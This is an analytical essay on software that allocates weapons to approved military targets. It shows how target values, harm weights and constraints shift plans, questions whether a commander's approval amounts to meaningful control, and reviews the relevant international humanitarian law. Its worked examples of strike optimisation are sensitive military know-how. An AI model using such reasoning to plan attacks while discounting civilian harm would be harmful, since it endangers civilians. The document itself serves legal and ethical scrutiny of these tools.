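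The number of rounds in the plan can change the best allocation in the first round. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender with a fixed number of interceptors per round. In one example, the defender has three interceptors per round and faces three missiles, which a single interceptor fails to stop with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. If the defender has only one round, it has to send one interceptor at each missile, since any missile it ignores will get through. With three rounds, the best opening is to send two interceptors at the hardest missile to stop, one at the next hardest and none at the easiest, which can be left for a later round.

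In an air campaign, the equivalent choice is whether to plan for tonight or for the whole week. A tool that plans only for tonight will use the small guided bombs if they raise tonight's score at all, rather than save them for a target near a school that may come up for attack on Thursday.

### Judgements already in the plan

All three targets in the example have human approval, and two strikes are available. Changing one setting at a time still produces five different plans.

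| Setting | Winning plan |
|---|---|
| Maximise the value destroyed and ignore harm | A and B |
| The same, but B is worth 5.7 instead of 6 | A and C |
| The same, but strikes on B succeed with probability 0.66 instead of 0.7 | A and C |
| Maximise the number of targets destroyed | B and C |
| Require at least an 80% chance of destroying A | A twice |
| Limit total expected harm to 3 | A and C |
| Charge 5 per unit of harm, and use every strike | A and C |
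| Charge 5 per unit of harm, and allow unused strikes | A only |

**Target values.** Cutting the value of B by 5%, from 6 to 5.7, is enough to take it out of the plan. Few officers could defend so small a difference, so the choice between B and C may depend on rounding. The numbers also matter more than the order. If officers only ranked the targets and the software converted the ranks to values of 3, 2 and 1, A and B would beat A and C by about 23% instead of 2%, making a close alternative look poor. The values may not come from officers at all. Pytlak and colleagues describe an earlier step in air defence, in which software estimates how dangerous each incoming object is, and these estimates guide which ones to engage first.

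An air force might measure success by the total value destroyed or by the number of targets destroyed. Counting targets favours B and C, because strikes on them are the most likely to succeed, even though A is worth the most. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm* takes the second approach and assigns no values to targets. Chen and colleagues recommend one rule for clearing an attack quickly or by a deadline, and another for wasting as few interceptors as possible.

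**The weight or limit on harm.** Most of the published formulas leave out harm to bystanders, which gives it a weight of zero. Mammadov and colleagues write that advanced algorithms of this type "minimize collateral damage", but their objective contains only the value of surviving targets and the cost of weapons. Better use of weapons may incidentally reduce harm to bystanders, as in the two-round example, but it can also increase it, as the choice of B over C shows.

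This omission is limited evidence about military tools, because most of these papers are about shooting down missiles and drones, where the main danger to civilians is that one gets through. A tool for bombing towns could easily include a term for civilian harm, and JNS reported that an automated system in an Israeli drill chose weapons partly to spare noncombatants.

If a tool limits expected harm, someone still has to decide whether the limit applies to each strike or to the whole plan. A limit of 3 on total expected harm rules out the combination of A and B, while a limit of 3 per strike allows it, and would allow a total of 135 over 45 strikes. If the tool instead weighs harm against target value, a sufficiently valuable target can outweigh any amount of harm.

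**Constraints** are conditions that a plan must meet whatever its score. Norkin suggests requiring a minimum chance of success for targets that planners must destroy "with almost certainty". In the example, requiring an 80% chance of destroying A uses both strikes and leaves none for B or C. A time restriction near a bakery and a ban on large bombs near homes are also constraints.

An easily overlooked constraint is whether the tool may leave weapons unused. The basic formula that Pytlak and colleagues use assigns every weapon to a target, although they note that nobody fires everything in practice and suggest adding a cost for each weapon. Norkin and Mammadov and colleagues allow weapons to stay unused. The last two rows of the table show the effect. When harm is weighted heavily and strikes can stay unused, the tool assigns none to C. If it has to use every strike, increasing the weight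 on harm cannot reduce the total number of strikes.

A screen that showed the two best plans and their expected harm would reveal the choice between B and C. This would work less well for 45 strikes, because the ten highest-scoring plans might differ only in which of two similar aircraft attacks the same warehouse. A more useful display would show the best plan at each of several limits on harm, following Norkin's method. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes generating several courses of action for larger operations and comparing them in a simulated wargame using numerical measures. If those measures do not include harm, adding more plans will not show the commander the trade-off.

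The solver's accuracy can also affect which plan it chooses. In one test by Pytlak and colleagues, an approximate method left 0.4% more surviving value than the best plan. That is a small difference in score, but plans with similar scores can differ greatly in harm. A and C score only 2% less than A and B but cause half the harm, and in a problem with thousands of targets, many quite different plans could score within half a percent of the best one.

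### When approved targets outnumber strikes

Target values have the most influence when there are fewer strikes than targets. With three strikes in the example, the best plan sends one to each target. The value of B could fall from 6 to about 3.5 without changing that plan, because a first strike on B would still add more than a second strike on A. With two strikes, the best plan leaves out B once its value falls below about 5.7.

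Pytlak and colleagues ran a case with 80 targets and 20 weapons. At least 60 targets had to go without an attack, and on average 62 survived. Spreading the strikes over three rounds made no real difference, because the valuable targets left always outnumbered the weapons. They observe that when there are no more weapons than targets, the solver concentrates on the most valuable targets and disregards the rest. The values people assign to targets therefore matter most when weapons are short, which also tends to make the calculation faster. With 10,000 targets, it took about 41 seconds for 5,000 weapons and three minutes for 10,000.

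Israeli planners had thousands of targets in their bank before the 2026 war with Iran, far more than any air force could strike in one night. Allocation determines which of the approved targets the air force attacks first. A low rank may only delay a strike if the list is fixed and the war is long, but a low-ranked building may never be attacked if analysts keep adding targets faster than aircraft can strike them. The larger the target bank, the less approval alone determines who is in danger on a particular night.

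A simple rule is sometimes enough to allocate scarce weapons. Chen and colleagues found that spreading interceptors evenly over the incoming missiles often works almost as well as the best possible policy, and they recommend it when nobody knows how hard each missile is to stop. An officer could check this rule at a glance. However, the defender in their study wants to stop every missile and does not rank them by value, so the rule does not help an air force that has 60 targets and 45 strikes and has to decide which 15 targets to leave out.

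### The case for explicit weights

Human planners make the same trade-offs without a formula. A team that chooses targets A and B over A and C is acting as if a unit of harm has a weight below 0.1, which is one hundredth of the value of target A. If a unit is one expected death, the team has given a life a numerical weight, even if every member would refuse to write it down. Another shift might choose A and C on the same facts, and nobody could say what weight either team had used.

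Someone has to enter a number for the weight given to harm, and other people can examine it. A legal adviser can ask why the weight is 0.05 and not 0.5. Testers can run last month's target lists with both weights and count how many strikes change and how much expected harm falls. In the three-target example, this test would show that moving from 0.05 to 0.5 reduces harm by two units and military value by 2%. It would also help a commander to meet the legal duty to choose the less harmful of targets that offer a similar military advantage, which is difficult when no one has listed the alternatives. Planners can also compare the tool's plans with those of human staff, as the US Air Force has done in tests of matching software. None of these tests would work on the unwritten habits of a planner who has since moved to another post.

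The argument is strongest for exact and greedy methods, where the weights are visible. Software that has learned from practice, as in Palmas's simulator, keeps a record of its reward but not of how it applies that reward in a particular case. A language model keeps even less of a record. Testers can still vary the inputs and see what changes, but they would have to infer from its answers how much weight it gives to harm, much as they would with a human planner.

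Explicit weights can also be less meaningful than they look. Autenrieb and Ostermann call the weights in conventional methods "brittle and scenario-dependent", because engineers have to tune them to get sensible plans in each situation. A harm weight chosen because it produced reasonable-looking plans may not express a considered view of what a life is worth. The harm estimates that the weight multiplies are also uncertain. If analysts estimate the expected harm at B as 3 because they do not know about a family in the basement, even a carefully debated weight will give the wrong answer.

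The benefits also depend on who is allowed to see the rules for setting weights. An armed force could publish these rules, or at least show them to military lawyers and independent inspectors, without revealing its targets.

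## Whether the power to approve a plan amounts to control over it

Militaries usually answer worries about software-made plans by pointing out that a person has to approve them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI cuts hours or days of work to seconds, DefenseScoop reported. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for Brazil's armed forces, builds human approval into the software for any recommendation that could affect weapons, and treats this as preserving meaningful human control.

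The power to approve a plan gives an officer control over single strikes. If the officer takes a warehouse off the night's target list, the software cannot send an aircraft to strike it, and the people in the flats next door are safer.

A refusal decides much less when the question is which plan to carry out. If an officer takes a warehouse off the list, the software assigns the two small guided bombs meant for it to another target. The officer has decided that the warehouse will not be hit that night, but not what the air force will hit instead. Someone who can only approve or reject a whole plan has two choices, although the number of possible plans is enormous.

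### Human staff and software

A natural reply is that commanders have always approved plans that other people built. At Central Command, according to Defense One (2026), a weaponeer, a lawyer and planners all contribute before operations staff issue orders. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes a similar division of work in NATO, drawing on exercises, targeting courses and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. The commander decides on the staff's recommendations without recalculating the blast radius.

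This work was not purely human even before the current tools, since weaponeers already relied on software for their estimates. Ekelhof also quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that human planners caught up in the daily routine can forget the commander's aims, until strikes become "blind target servicing".

Still, a staff gives a commander information that a plan on a screen may not. A weaponeer who notices the flats can mention them to the lawyer without being asked, while software reports only what its designers programmed it to report. A single program also produces one plan without dissent, whereas staff departments disagree, and the commander can learn where to look from an argument between the operations officer and the lawyer.

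A weaponeer who misjudges one type of roof gets only their own targets wrong, whereas a wrong setting in an allocation tool affects every target with that roof, in every plan, until somebody corrects it. However, one correction to the tool fixes the error in all of them, while a bad habit shared by half a planning staff has to be corrected in each person.

The number of people working on a plan also matters. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, 20 people in an American army corps used the Maven Smart System to do targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003. Many of the 2,000 were probably doing clerical work, and few would have challenged a strike. But the commander of the smaller team has far fewer colleagues who might know of a reason not to strike a target. The headquarters could have the people it frees up check plans, though the Israeli army colonel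 who described its AI tools in 2023 spoke of doing more with the same staff.

So the comparison with human staff supports the militaries' view only where commanders can question the system's plan as they would question human staff about theirs. The Brazilian proposal would partly allow this by requiring a justification for each recommendation, traceable to the data behind it. An officer could use that to find out why the warehouse is in the plan, but not whether a different plan would destroy almost as much and harm half as many people.

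### The power to frame the options

Political scientists have a simple model of what happens when one side makes a proposal and the other can only accept or refuse it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied referendums on public spending, such as school budgets. In their model, an official, the "agenda setter", proposes a budget, and if voters reject it, a fallback budget fixed by law applies. The official wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want.

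No published study appears to apply this model to military targeting, so the following numbers are only an analogy. Suppose a commander thinks four strikes are right for tonight, and dislikes a plan more the further it is from four in either direction. Rejecting the plan means no strikes at all. Zero and eight are equally far from four, so the commander will accept any plan of up to eight strikes if, as Romer and Rosenthal assume, people who are indifferent say yes. A proposer who wants as many strikes as possible will therefore propose eight. The commander would much rather have four, but can only choose between eight and zero.

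In general, with an ideal of $m$ and a lower fallback of $q$, the proposer can win approval for anything up to

$$2m - q$$

If the headquarters has a reserve plan of two strikes, the limit falls from eight strikes to six. If the reserve plan has four strikes, the commander gets four. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get voters to approve.

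There is reason to worry about approval even when commanders don't blindly trust the software. If planners can produce a decent raid by hand in two hours, a commander loses little by refusing the software's plan. In a campaign that depends on the software's pace, refusing may mean a night with hardly any strikes. Even a fully alert commander will then accept plans further from the ideal, because the alternative is worse.

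The model shows how far a plan can stray from the commander's preference and still be approved, but it does not predict how far a plan will stray. An allocation tool returns whichever plan scores highest on a formula that people gave it, rather than searching for the most extreme plan a commander will tolerate. If the formula matches the commander's priorities, the plan will be close to four. If the formula leaves out civilian harm, the plan might come out at seven, and the commander might still accept it.

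The proposer's power disappears if the commander can demand alternatives. Romer and Rosenthal attribute that power to barriers that keep out rival proposals, and a commander who can ask, for example, for the best plan with no more than four strikes has removed the barrier. Asking a human staff for a third plan takes hours of their work and uses up some goodwill, while running the program a third time may take only minutes, so a commander with a good tool could have more control in this respect than one with a good staff.

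However, more proposals from the same source do not always give the approver control. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who can make one proposal after another, adapting each to earlier votes. Under fairly general conditions, the setter always gets its preferred outcome, whatever the original fallback was. A single commander is less exposed than the voting group in this model, because someone who decides alone can at least keep the fallback by refusing every proposal.

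Romer and Rosenthal also assume that voters know exactly what they are voting on. A commander may think a plan is less harmful than it is, for example because nobody has recorded that a family lives in the office of a targeted warehouse. In Lupia's (1992) model of referendums, voters know more about the status quo than about the proposal and are unsure what the agenda setter wants, but they can use credible endorsements from others as a shortcut. A weaponeer's or lawyer's signature might help a commander in the same way, if the signer had checked sources other than the commander's screen.

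### Control spread across the targeting process

Both views concern control at the moment of approval. Ekelhof argues that this is the wrong place to look for it, because people make critical decisions throughout the targeting process, from the first choice of aims to the last check by the unit that flies the mission. Ekelhof cites some estimates that intelligence work makes up 85 to 90% of targeting. Blanchard and Bruun similarly note that force is used during mission execution, but the decision to use it can originate in any earlier phase.

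On this account, a commander can control a plan without studying it. If the commander decided on Monday that no large bomb may fall within 200 metres of an occupied home, and staff entered the rule correctly, it constrains every plan that week. A quick look at the plan on Thursday night may then be enough. A commander who spends an hour on Thursday's plan but had no say in the target values has less control than one would expect from the time spent.

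Ekelhof does not think that human involvement somewhere in the chain is enough. Each decision, including those that software makes, limits the later ones. A program that selects which data an analyst sees can be as influential as one that releases a weapon, possibly more so. Ekelhof thinks that software could also increase human control by helping people understand the situation better, and that the outcome depends on how armed forces reorganise the work around it. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, are wary even of the word "support", because it assumes that the software strengthens the human role.

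There is some evidence that the whole process matters more than any single part. Ekelhof cites research on American drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan, which found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the entire process, including planning and training, and not just on the aircraft.

When control is spread so widely, everyone can assume someone else is exercising it. The analyst approves the warehouse as a target and leaves the choice of bomb to the planners. The planners leave it to the tool, and the commander trusts that the planners have checked it. Ekelhof warns that responsibility may shift towards senior officers or software developers, or be lost altogether. The danger grows when one program takes over several stages.

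### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a way to distinguish control that is spread out from control that is missing. They agree that being "in the loop" is not enough, since a person may have too little information, too few options, or influence over only the less important parts of the process. They also argue that a person can control an action without being close to it. They draw on philosophers of free will who hold that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. From this they derive two conditions, both of which a system must meet.

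The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Its behaviour should therefore change if those reasons or facts were different in a way that mattered. One image classifier failed this test even though it told wolves from huskies almost perfectly. It relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

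An allocation tool can be right by luck in the same way. Suppose tonight's plan spares the block of flats, but only because the large bombs were needed elsewhere. Testers could discover this by running the tool again with plenty of large bombs available. The basic formula in the three-target example fails the condition because it ignores civilian harm, a reason the commander presumably cares about. A tool would also fail if its data left out a relevant fact, such as the bakery next to the warehouse.

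The "tracing" condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands its capabilities and possible effects, and understands that others may hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. Programmers may know the system's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the system.

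With an allocation tool, the person who understands a setting may not be the one who feels answerable for the strikes. Suppose a developer sets the weight on civilian harm to zero in a test version, expecting each headquarters to choose its own, while the commander assumes that any modern planning tool minimises harm. The commander would then feel answerable for strikes planned using a number that only the developer understood. Requiring an officer to set the weight, see its effect on past plans and sign for it would give one person both the understanding and the responsibility.

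In this account, operators also have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot should check the cockpit before take-off. Designers have a duty not to make that check too difficult. A commander who learns only during a war that the tool cannot produce a second plan may be responsible for not having checked in peacetime.

Meeting the two conditions does not guarantee good decisions. A commander who knowingly sets the weight on harm to zero, and gets plans that reflect that choice, controls the tool and is to blame for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also leave open whose reasons the system should track. A headquarters, a government and a military lawyer might each want a different weight on harm.

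Software that interprets orders would be harder to test. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that some AI agents built on language models take over so much initiative and interpretation that human judgement becomes ineffectual in the part of the process they handle. A tool that used a language model to work out what the commander meant by "prioritise launchers" would take over some of both, unlike a solver with a fixed formula, which takes over neither.

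### What a second check catches

Human approval is also supposed to catch mistakes, but how many it catches depends on what the reviewer can see. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are flawed. If a reviewer with independent information, such as fresh images of each site, catches 80% of the flawed recommendations, 20 remain, whereas 90 remain if a reviewer who sees only the tool's own data catches 10%. These rates are invented, although experimenters have measured how often people follow bad advice from machines.

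The low rate could occur even if the second reviewer is diligent. If 90 of the 100 flaws come from missing or outdated facts, such as a family having moved in since the target was approved, they do not show up in the tool's data. A perfect reviewer of that data would catch the other 10. A second perfect reviewer with the same screen would catch the same 10, so 90 flaws would remain after both had signed the plan.

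If each independent check takes half an hour, though, 1,000 checks would take 500 hours. Ten people working ten hours each could complete only 200.

| Type of review | Flaws caught | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer with the tool's data only | 10 | 90 |
| Two reviewers with the tool's data only | 10 | 90 |
| Independent check of all 1,000 | 80 | 20 |
| Independent check of 200 chosen at random | 16 | 84 |
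| Independent check of the 200 riskiest, if they contain half the flaws | 40 | 60 |

The random sample contains about 20 flaws, and the reviewers catch 16 of them, so reviewers with good information but too little time do barely better than those with plenty of time but the wrong information. Reviewing the riskiest strikes, such as those closest to homes, instead of a random sample helps considerably.

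Reviewers also reject sound recommendations. If the independent reviewer rejects 5% of the 900 sound recommendations, that adds 45 mistaken rejections to the 80 correct ones, so more than a third of all rejections are mistaken. A commander who notices this may start overruling the reviewer.

The arithmetic covers only flaws in individual strikes, so it leaves out plans in which every strike is reasonable but the plan as a whole is worse than an alternative.

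### Conditions for a meaningful approval

Two headquarters could both require a commander to approve every plan, yet give the commander very different degrees of control. According to these arguments, control depends on time, alternatives, independent information and freedom to refuse, which work only in combination. A commander who has eight hours but only the tool's data still leaves 90 flaws, and five alternative plans are of little use if all five rely on the same outdated record.

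Time is the feature that critics mention most. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, they warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). How much time a reviewer needs depends on the task. Confirming that a plan obeys a rule the commander has already set may take minutes, but checking whether people have moved into a building may require another drone flight.

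A choice between plans gives a commander control only if the plans differ in something the commander cares about. Branka Marijan argues in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that AI increasingly shapes which options look credible and how long people have to judge them. A commander who can change the limit on harm and see a new plan has much more say than one who can only approve or reject a plan, even if the software does all the calculation.

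Independent information is the hardest to provide, because tools like Maven are useful for bringing everything together in one place. Someone has to keep a separate source, or at least ask a person who knows the area, and has to be allowed to delay a strike based on what they learn.

A commander's freedom to reject a plan depends on what happens afterwards. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) calls "human in the loop" too thin a safeguard and proposes that staff should be able to reject the software's output without breaking the workflow, see which data and rules shaped it, and pass doubtful cases to a higher level. It also proposes preventing output from triggering an attack directly. Only this last measure concerns the formal separation between planning and ordering a strike. Being able to reject output without breaking the workflow matters more to a commander who dislikes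 the plan and has aircraft waiting. If the headquarters keeps a smaller plan ready that people have already checked, the commander can reject the software's plan and use that one instead.

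## How the law treats planning, recommending and authorising

Additional Protocol I, which governments added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, is the main treaty on choosing targets and limiting harm to civilians. Article 57 sets out precautions in attack, most of which apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A planner who never orders anyone to fire still has legal duties, so the law of attack still covers an allocation tool's work when the tool is called "planning software".

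### The duties of people who plan

Governments have disagreed about how far down the ranks these duties reach. When Switzerland joined the treaty, it declared that they applied only to officers commanding a battalion or larger unit, but it withdrew the declaration in 2005. Blanchard and Bruun write that people remain responsible for legal judgements and cannot transfer that responsibility to software. If a program picks the bomb for the warehouse, the people who set it up and rely on its plan must still take the care that the law requires of a weaponeer.

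| Duty under Article 57 | The allocation tool's part in it |
|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | Schedules strikes on the strength of earlier approvals |
| Take feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, to avoid or reduce civilian harm | Proposes the bomb, the aircraft and the hour |
| Do not launch an attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm | May estimate the harm, limit it or leave it out |
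| Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, choose the one expected to endanger civilians least | Ranks the targets and so determines which ones wait |
| Cancel or suspend an attack if the target proves not to be military or the harm would be excessive | May replan when new information arrives |

Governments usually read "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances at the time, including the military circumstances. A staff that needs two hours to rework a raid by hand can sometimes reasonably say it had no time to look for a less harmful version. That argument is much weaker when software can produce another plan in three minutes, so fast planning tools may raise the legal standard of care. The tools do not increase the supply of guided bombs, though, and most lawyers accept that a commander may save scarce ones for a target near a school. That is a choice about means of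 attack, and a person is responsible for it under Article 57.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage of using such a system, including stages completed before an operator sees any output. Wolf's example is software that sorts people into fighters and civilians. Commanders first decide which groups count as lawful targets, then choose a sorting method, and then the features the software will use, such as phone contacts. A careless choice at any of these stages makes a mistaken attack on a civilian more likely, and the operator may be unable to correct the error.

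The same reasoning applies to allocation. If the tool accepts target approvals of any age, somebody chose that setting, and it increases the risk of bombing a warehouse office that a family has since moved into. The software could instead refuse to schedule any target that nobody has checked for a week. That would be a precaution, and it would work even when the reviewing officer had only a few minutes.

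The duty to choose the less dangerous target applies most directly to ranking. In the earlier example with three approved targets, a strike on B had slightly more expected value than one on C but three times the expected harm. If B and C are both rocket stores supplying the same launchers, their military advantage is similar and the rule favours C, but the basic formula picks B because it ignores harm.

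A lawyer for the air force could still defend choosing B. The treaty does not define "similar", and a store and a headquarters may offer different kinds of advantage that are hard to compare. In the standard illustration, which is much simpler, an attacker who can cut a railway at either a station in a town or a bridge in open country should choose the bridge. The rule also protects civilians less if the air force intends to hit both targets within two days, because choosing C tonight only postpones the danger at B unless the delay gives people time to leave.

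### Proportionality

The rule of proportionality, in Articles 51 and 57, prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Compliance depends on what the attacker expected, so a strike may be lawful even if it unexpectedly kills many civilians, or unlawful even if by luck it kills none.

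Planners must take the other precautions even when a strike would be proportionate. Suppose analysts expect the large bomb to kill four people in the flats and the two small bombs to kill none. If the enemy is about to fire the rockets at a city, four deaths may not be excessive, but a planner who has the small bombs available must still use them to reduce the harm. A tool that only removes disproportionate strikes from its plans would therefore not check whether a less harmful strike was available.

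No formula defines "excessive". Lawyers ask what a reasonable military commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available, and the Red Cross's commentary on the treaty accepts that this leaves a fairly broad margin of judgement. An allocation tool, however, needs a number, either as a limit on harm or as a weight. Long before the current tools, American forces used a similar number, the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". If expected civilian deaths exceeded it, a commander had to ask a higher level for approval. Critics feared that officers would treat any number below it as acceptable, although the value did not define what was proportionate. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018.

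A harm limit in a planning tool carries the same risk. Two expected civilian deaths may be excessive in a strike on a nearly empty shed but lawful in a strike on a launcher that is ready to fire, yet both strikes would pass a limit of three. The tool can flag strikes for a person to examine, but a strike within the limit may still be unlawful.

A plan with many strikes also raises the question of what counts as the attack. Britain, Germany and several other countries declared on joining the treaty that the military advantage means the advantage of the attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts. Destroying one radar may achieve little by itself but open the way for 44 other strikes. But a commander who counts the advantage of the whole raid must, to be consistent, also count all of its harm. A tool that scores value across the plan but checks harm one strike at a time would be comparing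 the plan's total value with only part of its harm.

### Which rules bind Israel and the United States

Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to Additional Protocol I. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign it. Both are bound by customary international law, the rules that states generally follow because they accept them as law.

Much of the treaty is also customary law. Wolf thinks the duty to verify targets is probably customary, both in wars between states and in wars with armed groups. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US military academy at West Point, writes in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that both countries accept that the treaty's definition of a military objective reflects custom. He also treats the rules on feasible precautions and proportionality as binding on the Israeli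 military. In a 2006 case about targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court held that proportionality is customary law.

The duty to choose the target least dangerous to civilians, when several offer a similar military advantage, is less firmly established. The Red Cross's study of customary law includes it, but during the 1991 Gulf War the US Army said that it was not customary law and that an attacker could follow it if the mission and acceptable risk allowed. This disputed rule is the one that most closely fits an allocation tool's ranking of targets. The general duty to take feasible precautions still covers the choice of bomb and time of attack.

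### Rules on autonomous weapons

The separation between planning software and the order to strike matters much more for special rules on autonomous weapons, because most of these rules and proposals apply only if a machine selects and attacks targets without further human action.

The US defence department's Directive 3000.09, as reissued in January 2023, requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A weapon counts as "semi-autonomous", and faces less strict rules, if an operator has selected the targets, even if software then ranks them and times the shots. An American version of Fire Weaver would seem to fit this category, since people select each target and the software picks the shooter. A program that plans air raids but has no connection to a weapon may fall outside the directive.

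Both categories of weapon must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The directive does not define this in minutes per strike or number of alternatives. Its definitions are also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and calls for an update.

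Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) reports that the talks produced 11 guiding principles in 2019, which affirm that the law of war applies to all weapons and that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use them. The governments left open whether to negotiate a treaty.

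In November 2026 the convention's parties agreed to develop new rules within two years, but again did not settle whether the rules would be legally binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, said around 100 countries supported binding rules, with the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so a few opponents can block a stronger outcome, and some observers want to move the talks elsewhere. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blamed American and Russian opposition for the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

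Shortly before the conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* what such rules would mean for civilians facing "algorithmic warfare". The rules would probably change very little for allocation tools if they keep the usual definition of autonomous weapons. Fire Factory and Lochem both leave the order to strike to a person, according to Israeli officials, so even a complete ban would not affect them.

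Such a definition also gives armed forces and manufacturers a reason to keep an approval button in the system, whether or not anyone has time to use it properly. If a program sends orders to drones unless an officer objects within five minutes, requiring the officer to click "approve" within that time could take the program out of the category, even though the officer might know no more about the plan. Rules could reduce this problem by stating what a person must be able to see, question and change before approval counts as human control.

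Some discussions cover more than weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that policymakers paid particular attention to decision-support systems in 2025 because of reports from Gaza and Ukraine. That year the UN secretary-general published a first report on military AI, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) proposes that subsequent discussions address how precautions in attack apply to military AI, as well as shared practices for testing, legal review, auditing and review after an operation. These proposals would cover allocation tools that use AI, but they are not binding.

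National policies can also cover more than the Geneva talks do. Britain's defence ministry applies five ethical principles to AI used for military purposes, and one requires an assessment of a system's effects on people throughout the system's life. A British allocation tool that used AI would need that assessment even if it could never fire anything.

### Legal review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. A new bomb plainly needs this review, but lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software does. Blanchard and Bruun find that neither states nor experts have dealt with the question systematically.

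The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that a decision-support system is a "means" of warfare if it is built into a weapon platform, and a "method" of warfare if it influences how forces use their weapons. This would cover much of the software in use, including allocation tools, which are designed to specify which bomb goes where and when.

However, "influence" could cover too much. Weather forecasts and fuel spreadsheets also affect how an air force uses its bombs, but nobody expects lawyers to review them as methods of warfare. A sceptic could add that the bombs and aircraft in a plan have already passed review, and that people check the plan before each raid.

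A review of a bomb shows only that it can be used lawfully. If the targeting software habitually assigned large bombs to targets beside homes and kept small ones in reserve, that review would not reveal it, and an officer looking at one night's plan might not notice either. Running the software on a hundred invented raids could reveal the pattern. Armies test weapons in a similar way before buying them, which supports reviewing a tool that chooses between weapons, even if a fuel spreadsheet needs no review.

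A single legal review of the software would not be enough. A headquarters could reduce the weight given to civilian harm from 0.5 to 0.05 the day after the review, and the same program would then produce different plans. The review would have to set a permitted range for such settings, or lawyers would have to repeat it whenever somebody changed them.

Neither Israel nor the United States is bound by treaty to the Article 36 duty, and its status as customary law is doubtful. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. In 2023 it launched a non-binding declaration that encourages states to use steps such as legal reviews for military AI in general, not just weapons.

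### Does existing law already cover reliance on software?

Drawing on reports about Israeli systems since October 2023, Dorsey and Bo argue that using such tools can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. The pressures they identify are the speed of the work, errors in the system and users' biases. They want regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons.

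Their argument matters most for rules that depend on judgement. A commander can delegate the calculation of blast and fragment effects without giving up a legal decision, but deciding whether four deaths would be excessive, or whether two targets offer a similar advantage, requires legal judgement. If the tool's weights settle these questions and the commander approves the plan without knowing that they arose, it is hard to identify anyone who made the judgement. Blanchard and Bruun raise the related question of whether relying on advice based on probabilities erodes duties that depend on the circumstances of each attack. They find that this question has received little attention in the debate on autonomous weapons.

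Schmitt took a more favourable view in a Lieber Institute article published a year before Dorsey and Bo's work, arguing that the existing rules apply to these tools and that the tools can help people to follow them. Overlooked or misdirected intelligence is a common cause of mistaken strikes, and software can bring it to an analyst's attention and replace outdated data faster than people can. Schmitt also considers it arguable that failing to use such a system would sometimes break the duty to take feasible precautions.

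Schmitt acknowledges that people may accept whatever a system produces, and calls reports of this "especially troubling". But soldiers also tend to trust their own instincts over a machine, and commanders dislike losing control. Schmitt thinks critics who object that analysts spent 20 seconds on a Lavender target are viewing that step in isolation from the rest of the targeting process, which contains further checks.

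Careful human planning afterwards may make a target-nominating tool acceptable, but this justification is weaker for allocation tools. In Schmitt's account, Gospel and Lavender do not estimate civilian harm or identify precautions, because a separate "mission planning cell" of operators, planners, analysts and legal advisers does that afterwards. The cell decides whether and how to attack, considering which weapons are available, what else they could be used for, proportionality and precautions. An allocation tool takes over much of this work, and only the approval of the plan and the execution of the strikes remain after it.

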